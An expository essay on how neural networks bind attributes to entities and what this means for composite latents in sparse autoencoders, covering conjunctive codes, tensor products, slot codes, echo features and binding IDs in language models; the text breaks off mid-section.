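# Binding attributes to entities, and what it implies for composite dictionary latents

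## Features, dictionary latents and composite latents

In neural networks, binding means representing which attribute belongs to which entity. A language model that reads "the square is green and the circle is blue" has to register both shapes and both colors, and also which color belongs to which shape. Binding matters to interpretability, the field that tries to explain what goes on inside trained networks, partly because of one of the field's main tools, the sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a network's internal activity into a long list of parts, some of which stand for whole combinations such as "red triangle". To tell whether the network itself holds such a combination or the autoencoder created it, we need to know something about how networks bind.

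### The residual stream and its features

Most modern language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position, a transformer keeps one vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. Every layer reads from this vector through a linear projection and adds its result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. A layer's result stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

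The attention heads in a layer take information from the vector at one token and add it to the vector at another. The vector at "blue" can therefore also contain information about other tokens, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that the stream often reserves some of its space for this. So the architecture alone does not determine how many entities a single vector has to describe.

As for how a vector carries information at all, most interpretability work starts from the assumption that features are directions. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write it as

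$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is a vector of length one that stands for feature $i$, and $a_i$ is the strength of that feature in the activation $x$. At the token "Canada", to borrow an example from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, the vector might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". If all the directions are at right angles, the inner product of $x$ with $v_i$ gives back $a_i$ exactly, because every other term drops out.

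A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, and there are many more concepts than that. A network can fit more of them in by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies it in networks small enough to understand fully. Because these directions overlap slightly, the inner product returns $a_i$ plus a little interference from every other active feature. The interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once, which is why this literature often discusses sparsity (most $a_i$ being zero for any given input).

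### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector

If activations really are sums of a few directions out of a long list, it should be possible to recover the list from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to do this. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector into a longer and mostly empty list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns that list back into an approximation of the original vector:

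$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. The columns together make up the dictionary. In the classic version, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

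The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by $\lambda$, which pushes most activations to zero. SAE training usually fixes every decoder column at length one, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest activations for each input. In both cases, the average number of active latents per input is called L0.

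Neither term of the loss measures interpretability, but researchers hope that a sparse description will also be an interpretable one. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) calls sparsity an imperfect proxy for interpretability, and composite latents are one case where the proxy fails.

### One latent or two

Suppose a network represents a red triangle as the sum of a "red" direction and a "triangle" direction. A factored dictionary has a latent for each, and both are active on this input. Another dictionary could instead have a single composite latent, "red triangle", whose direction lies midway between the two. Both dictionaries reconstruct this input identically.

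Networks can also encode attributes either jointly or separately. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, compares a code with one neuron for every pair of colour and shape against a code with separate neurons for colours and for shapes. With five colours and three shapes, the first code needs 15 neurons and the second needs 8. With twenty of each, they need 400 and 40. An SAE's dictionary can differ from the code of the network it was trained on, though. The network may store "red" and "triangle" separately while the dictionary lists "red triangle", and anyone who reads the dictionary as a list of what the network represents will then get the wrong list.

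The sparsity penalty can favour composite latents. Suppose "red" and "triangle" are perpendicular and both present at strength 1. The factored dictionary has an L1 penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. The composite latent points along the diagonal and reaches the same point with an activation of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so its penalty is 29% lower, and it uses one active latent instead of two. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, made this argument early on and also worried that an SAE with too few latents may use one for a common combination and leave a rarer feature out of the dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the penalty favours the composite even when the network treats colour and shape as independent.

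Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the argument on synthetic data, where the true features are known. Each data vector combined one of two colour-like features with one of two shape-like features, and all four pairs were equally likely. A tiny network learned to compress the four feature values into two dimensions and reconstruct them. It stored the two colours as opposite directions on one axis and the two shapes as opposite directions on the other. SAEs trained on the two-dimensional activations mostly learned the diagonals, which correspond to colour-shape pairs. When colour and shape always had equal strength, only one of five SAEs found even a single true feature. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned pairs almost uniformly across the learning rates and penalty weights tested. Till had proposed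 an extra penalty on non-perpendicular directions as a fix, but it did not help.

It is debatable how much this shows. In the equal-strength data every point lies on a diagonal, so the diagonals could reasonably be considered the real features. A commenter made this objection under the post, and Anders largely agreed, adding that two sets of mutually exclusive features were probably not the best way to study the problem. The data with independent strengths are less open to the objection, but the diagonals still lower the sparsity penalty there, by a smaller amount. For a point with strengths $a$ and $b$, the penalty is $a + b$ with the true features and $\sqrt{2}\max(a,b)$ with the diagonals. If both strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, these average 1 and about 0.94. Two colours and two shapes are also a special case, because there are as many pairs as features and a dictionary of pairs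 needs no extra latents. With ten of each, it would need 100 latents instead of 20, and Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to return to the true features as the sets grow.

They also ran a variant in which 75% of the data vectors contained only one feature. More SAEs found the true features, but not reliably. This is odd because the true features now give the lower average penalty. A lone feature of strength $a$ incurs a penalty of $a$ on its own axis and $\sqrt{2}\,a$ when two diagonals represent it together. If the network lays its features out as before, the average penalty is about 0.63 for the true features and 0.77 for the pairs. The SAEs that still settled on pairs in this variant probably failed to optimise their objective, which is a different problem from the one Till described.

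A limit on the number of active latents has a similar effect, at least when it is too strict. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built toy data with five features, two of them active on average, where one feature tended to occur alongside each of the other four. An SAE allowed two active latents per input recovered all five features. With a limit of 1.8, an SAE that started from the correct solution drifted until the latents for the other four features each contained a little of the first. In a larger toy dataset with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE limited to five active latents reached a squared error of 2.73. The correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so the training objective favored the wrong dictionary. With the right limit, SAEs recovered the true features in both datasets. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think most SAEs in common use are set too sparse.

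That makes composites look more like a fixable artefact. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) go further in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree" to save effort. The word works until a tree turns up on its own, and then the speaker also needs the word "nosidewalk" to cancel half of the first. So if the parts sometimes occur separately, there is a reason to have words for the parts. They prove a version of this for dictionaries, showing that under certain conditions, and with the sparsity set appropriately, larger dictionaries recover more of the underlying features, starting with the most common. Two features that always occur together remain inseparable. In SAEs trained on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger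 dictionary, up to 131,072 latents.

This is decent evidence that large dictionaries do not just break down into ever finer combinations, but it is weaker evidence about binding, because the vectors summarise whole texts and the theory assumes that each one is a sum of features without saying what the features are. If a network had a direction for "red triangle", that assumption would allow it to be a feature in its own right.

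### Composition and binding

The discussion so far has been about composition, which is how a network or a dictionary stores the attributes of one object. Binding becomes a problem when there are several objects and the attributes of each have to be kept together. The two are easy to confuse because "red triangle" is used as an example of both.

"Red" plus "triangle" fully describes a scene with a single object, because the colour can only belong to that object. When one vector represents two objects, the sum of "green", "square", "blue" and "circle" is the same whichever shape has which colour. A code with a unit for every colour-shape pair avoids this ambiguity, and Olah notes that it can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time. Composite latents would therefore record which colour belongs to which shape when there are two objects, whereas with one object they only reduce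 the sparsity penalty.

In the toy data of Anders and colleagues, every data vector held one colour-like feature and one shape-like feature, or in the 75% variant often only one of the two. No vector described two objects, so binding never arose, and the SAEs did not need their composite latents to track which colour went with which shape. Binding is also absent from the toy data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, which have correlated features but nothing that plays the role of an object. These experiments are good evidence about what sparsity does to a dictionary, but they don't test whether a network that has to keep track of two coloured shapes would learn a "red triangle" direction.

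Dictionaries for real language models also contain latents that look composite. The SAE may have merged two features, or the network itself may represent the conjunction. Looking at which inputs activate the latent cannot distinguish these explanations, because a red triangle activates it in either case. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations, cannot distinguish them either. Olah observes that in a network with one neuron per color-shape pair, a probe for "red" would succeed by adding up the neurons for all the red pairs, even though the network has no feature for red.

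Researchers usually address this by changing an activation and observing how the output changes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the interchange intervention, in which the experimenter runs a model on a base input but sets some of its internal variables to the values they take on a different, source input. For example, the base input might be "the square is green and the circle is blue", and the source input "the square is red and the circle is blue". At a chosen layer, the experimenter replaces the vector at "green" with the vector at "red" from the source run. If the model now answers "red" when asked for the square's colour, the swapped-in vector carried colour information that the model used.

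Swapping a whole vector moves everything in it, so a result like this does not show which part of the vector mattered. To narrow this down, researchers can apply a change of coordinates and swap only a chosen subspace, leaving the rest of the base run's vector in place. To test a proposed algorithm, they make many such swaps and measure how often the model's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Geiger and colleagues call this proportion interchange intervention accuracy. A high score supports the algorithm for the inputs and swaps tested, but the test can miss a second mechanism that matters only on other inputs.

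Unlike the toy networks, a transformer keeps a separate vector at every token. It could in principle leave "green" at one position and "blue" at another and link each to its shape, without putting two pairs in the same vector. In that case factored features might be all it needs. If several pairs have to share a vector, a plain sum of colours and shapes is not enough and the network has to add something, though this could take less capacity than a direction for every pair. This leaves open whether binding ever forces a network to hold explicit conjunctions.

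## The binding problem and the codes that solve it within one vector

A plain sum of color and shape vectors doesn't record which color goes with which shape. Let red be (1, 0, 0, 0), blue (0, 1, 0, 0), square (0, 0, 1, 0) and circle (0, 0, 0, 1). A red square and a blue circle add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do a red circle and a blue square. The two sums would be equal for any other four vectors, in any number of dimensions, because addition ignores order. A linear probe or a hundred more layers reading the vector would receive the same input for both scenes and have to give the same output.

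A plain sum of feature vectors loses little information about which features belong together. With 8 colours, 8 shapes and two objects that differ in both, there are 28 × 28 = 784 possible sums but 1,568 possible scenes. Each sum fits two scenes, so exactly one bit is missing. With five objects, each sum fits 5! = 120 scenes, and just under seven bits are missing. In principle, then, a network needs very little extra capacity to record the pairing. It could even do so by giving each object's features a different strength. If the first object has strength 2 and the second has strength 1, a red square and a blue circle become (2, 1, 2, 1), in the order red, blue, square, circle, while a red circle and a blue square become (2, 1, 1, 2). But a feature's strength can then no longer represent anything else, such as how vivid the red is.

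There is some evidence that networks do add features up, at least roughly. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, gave a vision transformer an image of an elephant, an image of a pink ball and an image of both. The representations of the first two images added up to something close to the representation of the third. In a separate example, "elephant" plus "pink ball" minus "ball" landed near "pink elephant", with a cosine similarity of 0.92. If both relations held exactly, they would imply

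$$f(\text{elephant, pink ball}) = f(\text{elephant}) + f(\text{ball}) + f(\text{pink}) = f(\text{pink elephant, ball})$$

and the network could not tell the two scenes apart. A network that can tell them apart must break additivity somewhere. It has room to do so, since a vector with a cosine of 0.92 to the prediction still has about 39% of its length at right angles to it. Klindt and colleagues themselves list binding among the open problems for their additive picture.

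The ambiguity also gives a simple test for composite latents. An SAE's encoder receives only the activation vector. If that vector is a plain sum of attribute vectors with equal strengths, a "red square" latent has to respond equally to a red square beside a blue circle and to a red circle beside a blue square. If the latent responds to the first scene but not the second, the activation vector must already contain information about the pairing. The test does not show what form this information takes.

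### From Rosenblatt to Fodor and Pylyshyn

The binding problem is about as old as neural networks. In 1961 Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron, described a network with four output units, for "triangle", "square", "top" and "bottom". All four units switch on both for a triangle above a square and for a square above a triangle, so the output doesn't show which shape is on top. According to Wattenberg and Viégas, the suspicion that a network needs a sequence of observations to represent complex relations goes back to Rosenblatt.

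In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (1981), Christoph von der Malsburg proposed timing as a solution. Neurons that respond to the same object could fire in step with each other and out of step with the neurons for other objects. The same four units could then represent both scenes, because their timing would indicate which attributes belong together. An activation vector in a transformer has no timing of this kind, so it would need another way to mark the pairing.

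Around the same time, Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt found that people can lose the pairing too. In *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (1982), they briefly showed people a row of three coloured letters with a black digit at each end. People had to report the digits first, which drew their attention away from the letters. They then often reported a letter in the colour of one of its neighbours. They made this mistake more often than they reported a colour or letter that had not been shown. They also made the mistake when matching items instead of naming them, so a slip of verbal memory is an unlikely explanation. Treisman theorised that people perceive colours and shapes separately and need attention to join them.

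In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used the problem to argue against neural networks as models of thought. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". We should expect this if thoughts are structures of symbols, because both sentences combine the same parts by the same rule. A network that only associates active units has no parts to rearrange, so nothing guarantees that a network that understands one sentence will understand the other. They argued that a network with such parts would just be a new way to implement a symbol system.

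A code has to represent which color goes with which shape, and it should represent "red circle" in a way that follows from how it represents "red square" and "blue circle". In a plain sum, "red" contributes the same vector whichever object it belongs to. The codes below all make that vector depend on either the shape "red" goes with or a slot that the network assigns to the object.

### A direction for every pair

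The most direct solution is a conjunctive code, which has a separate direction $e_{c,s}$ for each combination of colour $c$ and shape $s$. The representation of a scene is the sum over its objects:

$$x = \sum_k e_{c_k,\,s_k}$$

If the vector has one coordinate each for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, the original scene is (1, 0, 0, 1) and the swapped one is (0, 1, 1, 0). A reader finds the colour of the square by comparing the "red square" and "blue square" coordinates.

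The main drawback of a conjunctive code is the number of directions it needs, which is 64 for eight colours and eight shapes and would be 512 if eight sizes were added. Another drawback is that the directions for "red square" and "red circle" need not have anything in common, so a later layer may have to learn the same thing about red things eight times, once per shape. A conjunctive code therefore solves the binding problem without addressing Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

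The neuroscientist Simon Thorpe described several codes for coloured shapes in 1989, and Olah took the comparison in the previous section from them. Thorpe's local code is the conjunctive code with one neuron per pair, and his semi-local code is the plain sum. His dense code represents each coloured shape by an arbitrary on-off pattern across four neurons, which have sixteen possible patterns. His semi-distributed code, like the semi-local code, represents colour and shape separately, but it spreads each over shared neurons, so that neurons A and B together might mean "green" and D and E together "square".

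Olah thinks that composition, which describes an object through independent parts, competes with superposition for the same capacity, and that placing these codes on a scale from local to distributed confuses the two. A layer of $m$ on-off neurons has $2^m$ patterns. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, they need $2^n$ patterns, so the layer can represent at most $m$ of them. If only one item is present at a time, the layer can represent up to $2^m$ items. Real features fall between these two cases. Most combinations never occur, so the patterns they would have used are free for other features.

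Representing two objects in one vector is also a case of composition, and Thorpe's dense code does it badly. Suppose the pattern for a red square is 0011 and the pattern for a blue circle is 0101. Switching on every neuron used by either object gives 0111, which is the pattern for some third object. The local code avoids this problem, but it has more capacity than this task requires. Its 64 neurons could represent any subset of the 64 coloured shapes, including all of them at once. Only 2,081 scenes contain at most two different objects, and twelve on-off neurons have enough patterns to represent them all. So a network that rarely has to represent more than a few objects at once could store its 64 pair directions in superposition, in far fewer than 64 dimensions. The number of dimensions may then be manageable, but the network still has to learn 64 unrelated directions.

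### Multiplying colour by shape

Paul Smolensky's tensor product representation, from 1990, builds the code for each pair out of its members. Every colour has a vector $c$ and every shape a vector $s$. To bind them, the network forms their outer product, a table with every entry of $c$ multiplied by every entry of $s$, and it adds up the tables for all objects:

$$M = \sum_k c_k\, s_k^{\top}$$

If red and square are both (1, 0), and blue and circle are both (0, 1), the two scenes become

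$$M_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{swapped}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

with a row for each colour and a column for each shape. Multiplying the table by one member of a pair recovers the other. For the original scene,

$$M s_{\text{square}} = c_{\text{red}}\,(s_{\text{square}} \cdot s_{\text{square}}) + c_{\text{blue}}\,(s_{\text{circle}} \cdot s_{\text{square}}) = c_{\text{red}}$$

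because the two shape vectors are perpendicular. Multiplying by a colour from the other side gives the shape. This step is called unbinding.

If the shape vectors overlap, multiplying by one of them also returns some of the other shape's colour. For example, if circle is (0.6, 0.8) instead, multiplying by the square vector gives red plus 0.6 times blue. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) gives exactly red, because that vector's inner product is 1 with square and 0 with circle. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that such unbinding vectors always exist if the vectors they have to separate are linearly independent.

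With one coordinate per colour and per shape, as in the first example, the entries of the table are the conjunctive code. But here sixteen vectors, one for each colour and shape, determine the codes for all 64 pairs, so a pair that is new to the network already has a code if its colour and its shape do. This is the kind of answer that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge requires.

The outer product of two vectors of 512 numbers has 262,144 numbers, so it no longer fits in the space the vectors came from. Wattenberg and Viégas call the construction a cheat for this reason and describe much of the later literature as a bag of tricks for getting around the problem. That literature is known as vector symbolic architectures, and its designs usually have one operation for putting items into a set and another for binding them. *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020) gives the example of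 a record for the USA, which is formed by binding "currency" to "dollar" and "capital" to "Washington DC" and adding the results.

One of these tricks is to multiply two vectors entry by entry, which keeps the length the same. *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2022) uses this kind of binding for coloured shapes in a visual reasoning test. Suppose that each colour and shape is a random list of +1s and −1s. The scene is then

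$$x = \text{red} \odot \text{square} + \text{blue} \odot \text{circle}$$

where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Multiplying again by "square" cancels the square in the first term, since every entry of "square" times itself is 1. What remains is red plus a term that looks like random noise. In a vector of 512 entries, the noise typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with any given colour, so red is easy to pick out. Every additional object adds another noise term.

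McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, note that all the major designs in this family are special cases of a tensor product followed by a linear map. Researchers can therefore use a single test to look for the whole family in a trained network, but a positive result does not show which member the network uses.

### Slots made of matrices

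A network can also keep the pairing by giving each object a slot. Let $x$ be the ordinary sum of features for one object and $y$ the sum for the other. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a code with two fixed matrices, one per slot:

$$r = Ax + By$$

For our scene, $x$ is red plus square and $y$ is blue plus circle. In the simplest case, $A$ copies its input into the first four coordinates of an eight-number vector and $B$ copies its input into the last four. Each half lists red, blue, square and circle in that order, so the original scene is (1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1) and the swapped scene is (1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0).

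The slots can share coordinates, though. If the feature directions $v_i$ are nearly perpendicular to each other and the space is large enough, applying random rotations $A$ and $B$ gives directions $Av_i$ and $Bv_i$ that are all nearly perpendicular too. A reader can then check for red in the first slot with the inner product $\langle r, A v_{\text{red}} \rangle$. To find the colour of the square, it has to find the slot containing "square" and then read the colour from that slot. Gallant and Okaywe (2015), in *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences*, designed an architecture around this kind of binding and showed that random matrix entries are good enough.

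The number of directions grows with the number of slots, and so does the interference between them. Two slots need 32 directions in our example, and five would need 80. A third object also needs a third matrix, while a conjunctive code or a tensor product can add another term. The code also needs a way to assign objects to slots. A red square and a blue circle together have two encodings, depending on which object goes in the first slot, so a later layer that detects red squares has to check every slot.

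Slots look like the most natural code for a transformer. An attention head takes the vector at another token, multiplies it by a matrix and adds the result to the current vector, which is close to adding $By$. Wattenberg and Viégas caution that a head's matrix usually has low rank, so it copies only part of the other vector. They also note that the process includes nonlinear steps and that nothing guarantees that the matrices of different heads are far apart. If $A$ and $B$ were nearly equal, $Ax + By$ would be nearly $A(x + y)$, and the pairing would be lost again.

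Mathematically, slots are also a special case of the tensor product. Suppose we give each slot a vector, bind each feature to its slot's vector, and apply a linear map to the result. For a fixed slot vector, the output is a linear function of the feature, as it is when we multiply the feature by $A$ or $B$. In Smolensky's terms, the features are fillers and the slots are roles. Most of the recent evidence for tensor products in language models is about words in positions, such as "actor" as the subject of a sentence, so it is evidence about slots. Language models may also mark pairs with binding IDs, which are tags with no fixed meaning.

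### What an ideal dictionary would list

Now suppose that someone trains a dictionary on vectors from each of these codes, and that the dictionary learner is ideal, meaning that it returns exactly the directions whose sparse sums produced the data. With 8 colours, 8 shapes and two objects, it would return the following:

| Code | Red square and blue circle | Directions in the dictionary | Active for this scene |
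|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | red + square + blue + circle | 16 | 4 |
| Conjunctive code | (red square) + (blue circle) | 64 | 2 |
| Two slots | A(red + square) + B(blue + circle) | 32 | 4 |
| Projected tensor product | π(red × square) + π(blue × circle) | 64, generated by 16 factors | 2 |

Here × stands for the outer product and π for a linear map back to the original number of dimensions.

The 32 directions for two slots represent every concept twice. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. In their derivation, $x$ and $y$ are independent random sums of the same $m$ features, each present with probability $1/m$, and the data are vectors $x + Ay$. If $A$ is random, these vectors look exactly like sparse sums of $2m$ unrelated directions. A good dictionary learner finds all $2m$, but its output doesn't show that $v_{\text{red}}$ and $Av_{\text{red}}$ both mean red.

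Echo features could also make it harder to change a model's behaviour. Wattenberg and Viégas give a hypothetical example in which a layer adds $A$ times the previous token's vector to the current one, and the model has a direction $v$ for toxic content. A probe for toxicity might then learn $v + Av$. If its training data came only from harmless words at the end of prompts, it might learn $Av$ alone, because the toxicity was always in the previous token. Both probes would predict well, but the next layers may react much more strongly to $v$ than to $Av$, so the best vector for making the output less toxic would be a different mixture of the two. They offer this as a possible reason why several studies found that the best direction for predicting a behaviour was not the best one for steering it.

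Based on their argument, we can look for echoes by checking whether a single matrix maps many latents onto other latents with the same meaning. If one does, the dictionary probably contains slots. With that matrix, we could also describe the dictionary much more briefly, as 16 concepts and a rule for copying them.

With $m$ features on each side, the projected tensor product has $m^2$ possible directions, and many of the combinations are rare. In our example, each colour occurs in a quarter of all two-object scenes if the colours always differ, but a given pair occurs in about one in 32. With thousands of features, most pairs might never be common enough for a dictionary learner to find. Wattenberg and Viégas call such hidden features dark matter. They also point to an early SAE study of a small language model, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), which found one latent for prepositions in scientific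 text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. An outer product of "preposition" and "topic" would produce latents like these. They aren't conclusive evidence that the network uses one, though, because an SAE can merge features that the network keeps separate, as the sidewalk-and-tree example in the previous section illustrates.

The conjunctive code and the projected tensor product give dictionaries of the same size, with the same number of active latents, so they can differ only in how the 64 directions relate to each other. But if the eight colour vectors are linearly independent, and the eight shape vectors are too, then so are their 64 outer products, and a linear map can send those to any 64 directions. Every conjunctive code then counts as a projected tensor product. Saying that 16 factors generate the dictionary is therefore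 informative only if the factors have fewer dimensions than there are colours or shapes, or if they correctly predict the direction of a pair that was not used to fit them.

In the slot code, every object contributes one colour and one shape to its slot, both at full strength. A sparsity penalty favours composites under these conditions, so a real SAE could learn a latent for "red square in the first slot" even though the network has no such direction. If it did this for every colour-shape pair in each slot, the dictionary would have 128 latents instead of 32.

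*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) adds products of latent activations to the decoder, so the dictionary can combine its own latents instead of storing a long list of pairs. If "star" and "coffee" are both active, the decoder can add a direction for "Starbucks", which then doesn't need a separate latent. In tests on four language models, the method improved probing scores by about 8% on average at a similar reconstruction error. It helps with composition but, at least in its basic form, not with binding. In our two-object scene, the latents for red, blue, square and circle are all active. The product for "red and square" is then as large as the product for "red and circle", and the decoder produces the same vector for both pairings of color and shape. The products could track the pairing only if the activations differed between the objects or the latents were specific to a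 slot.

### Tests of the predictions

Wattenberg and Viégas ended their survey with a list of experiments, one of which was to train dictionaries on synthetic versions of these codes and see whether echo features and the many pair directions appear. Two years later, nobody seems to have published exactly that experiment, though two synthetic set-ups come close. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) trains SAEs on plain sums of up to 100 known features in 50 dimensions and tests whether the latents combine predictably, but its features co-occur only by chance and there are no objects to bind. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) gives each of 1,024 concepts two directions with a chosen cosine between them, which is very close to an echo feature, but one direction is for images and the other for text, and they never have to share a vector. So the count of 32 for two slots is still a prediction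 about what SAEs would do, although the mathematics behind it is simple.

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) tested the tensor product idea in OthelloGPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. A single activation vector of 512 numbers encodes whether each of the 64 squares is empty, the current player's or the opponent's. Ordinary linear probes read these states using 192 separate directions, one for each combination of square and state. Lee and colleagues instead trained a probe with one vector per square, one vector per state and a shared map that connects them to the activations. With 52 dimensions for the squares and 2 for the states, it reached 99% accuracy using 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probes. A generic compression of the 192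 directions to the same number of parameters reached 85%.

The tensor probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence than it seems that 67 factors can generate the dictionary of 192 pairs. Lee and colleagues ran a control with synthetic data, in which they drew a random vector for every pair of square and state and encoded each board as the sum of its 64 vectors. This pure conjunctive code has no factors in it, yet the probe still reached 99%. The geometry of the square vectors is better evidence. In the probe for OthelloGPT, squares close to each other on the board tended to have similar vectors. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in similarity, compared with 24% for the random code. So the network's pair directions do have some shared structure, but Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT itself represents squares and states as separate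 factors.

A stricter test leaves some pairs out. McCoy and colleagues did this with small networks that had to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters, where each pair is a letter and its position. In an ordinary transformer, each vector may need to hold only one letter, so they also built a version in which a single vector had to carry the whole list. They fitted a tensor product to each network's vectors, replaced the real vectors with the fitted ones and checked whether the rest of the network still gave the right answer. With suitable positions as roles, it did so at least 97% of the time on average for every task and architecture. A plain sum of letters did badly on these tasks, but it worked well when the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, which makes their original order irrelevant. So the same architectures encode the pairing when the task requires it, but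 can do without it otherwise.

This alone does not rule out a conjunctive code, for the reason given above. McCoy and colleagues therefore refitted the tensor product without certain pairs, such as C in third position, and tested it on lists that contained them. If the network stored each pair as an unrelated direction, the fit would determine which letters were left over but not their positions. With three such letters, it would be right one time in six, the same as guessing among the $n!$ pairings that a plain sum leaves open. The fit did far better than this in nearly all the small networks, and it also did better for the vectors that language models store at the full stop after a list or sentence. The procedure failed, as it should, on artificial codes that McCoy and colleagues had built without shared factors.

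I would count this as fairly strong evidence against purely conjunctive codes in these networks.

The networks themselves were trained on the omitted pairs, though, so the result concerns how they store familiar pairs. A network could store those systematically and still fail on a new one. McCoy and colleagues also leave open the possibility that a network has separate directions for some pairs in addition to the shared factors.

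Zhang and McCoy took sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations as possible subjects and objects, and fitted tensor products to the sentence vectors of six language and embedding models. From each fit they calculated an SAE, without training it, that had one latent for every word in every position. "Actor" as subject and "actor" as object therefore got separate latents, as the echo prediction implies. These SAEs explained 96% of the variance on average, slightly less than trained ones.

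So a dictionary of echoes can describe these vectors well, but it is harder to say whether ordinary SAEs learn one. Zhang and McCoy scored each latent by how reliably it was more active when a given word was in a given position than when it wasn't, and SAEs trained without supervision scored between 73% and 98%. But an "actor" latent that ignored position would score about 99% for "actor as subject", because the actor is the object in only about one in 77 of the other sentences. A sharper test would compare only sentences that contain the actor, half with it as subject and half with it as object.

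## Binding identifiers in language models

The codes in the previous section all pack several objects into one vector. A transformer can often avoid this by leaving "green" and "blue" at their own tokens. It still needs to record that green belongs to the square, and could do so by adding matching tags to the "green" and "square" tokens. Wattenberg and Viégas compare this to a database, which links two records through a shared identifier.

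In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found evidence for such tags in language models of the time and called them binding IDs.

### Tags on separate tokens

In their main task, a prompt might state that Alice's home is the capital of France and Bob's is the capital of Thailand, and end with the question of which city Bob lives in. The weights can store the fact, learned in training, that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand. But only the prompt connects Bob with Thailand, so the activations have to contain that pairing.

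Call the names entities and the countries attributes, and number the pairs from 0. In the proposed mechanism, the model gives the $k$-th pair a tag that does not depend on which name or country it contains. It stores the name and its tag at the name's token, and the country and its tag at the country's token. The simplest way to combine a word with a tag is to add two vectors:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

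Here $f_E(e)$ represents the entity, $f_A(a)$ represents the attribute, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the tags for pair $k$. The functions $\Gamma_E$ and $\Gamma_A$ are called binding functions. The two tags of a pair can be different vectors, as long as later layers can recognise that they match. For the example, the model would store:

| Token | Word | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | $f_E(\text{Alice})$ | $b_E(0)$ |
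| France | $f_A(\text{France})$ | $b_A(0)$ |
| Bob | $f_E(\text{Bob})$ | $b_E(1)$ |
| Thailand | $f_A(\text{Thailand})$ | $b_A(1)$ |

To answer the question about Bob, the model finds the tag that goes with Bob, looks for the country with the matching tag, and gets Thailand. None of the four vectors has to contain a complete pair.

A transformer could also solve the task in other ways. "France" comes after "Alice" in the prompt, so an attention head could copy "Alice" into the vector at "France", and that vector would then hold both the name and the country. The model could also pick the country closest to the name in the prompt, regardless of what the vectors contain. Feng and Steinhardt's first two experiments test these alternatives.

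### Swapping and moving whole activations

Both experiments used LLaMA-30b, a language model Meta released in 2023. In the first, an interchange intervention, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at one token, in every layer, with those from a second prompt. They kept the activations at the other context tokens fixed, including later tokens that the change would normally have affected. This tested what each vector contributed to the answer, rather than how the model had built that vector. For names, they also replaced the activations at the following token, which turned out to contain binding information too.

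Suppose that in the second prompt Carol lives in the capital of Italy and David in the capital of Japan, and we copy the activations at "Italy" over the first prompt's activations at "France". If the vector at "Italy" identified its partner by containing "Carol", the model would no longer find a country for Alice. If it instead contains a tag for the first pair, that tag matches Alice's, and the model should output that Alice lives in Rome.

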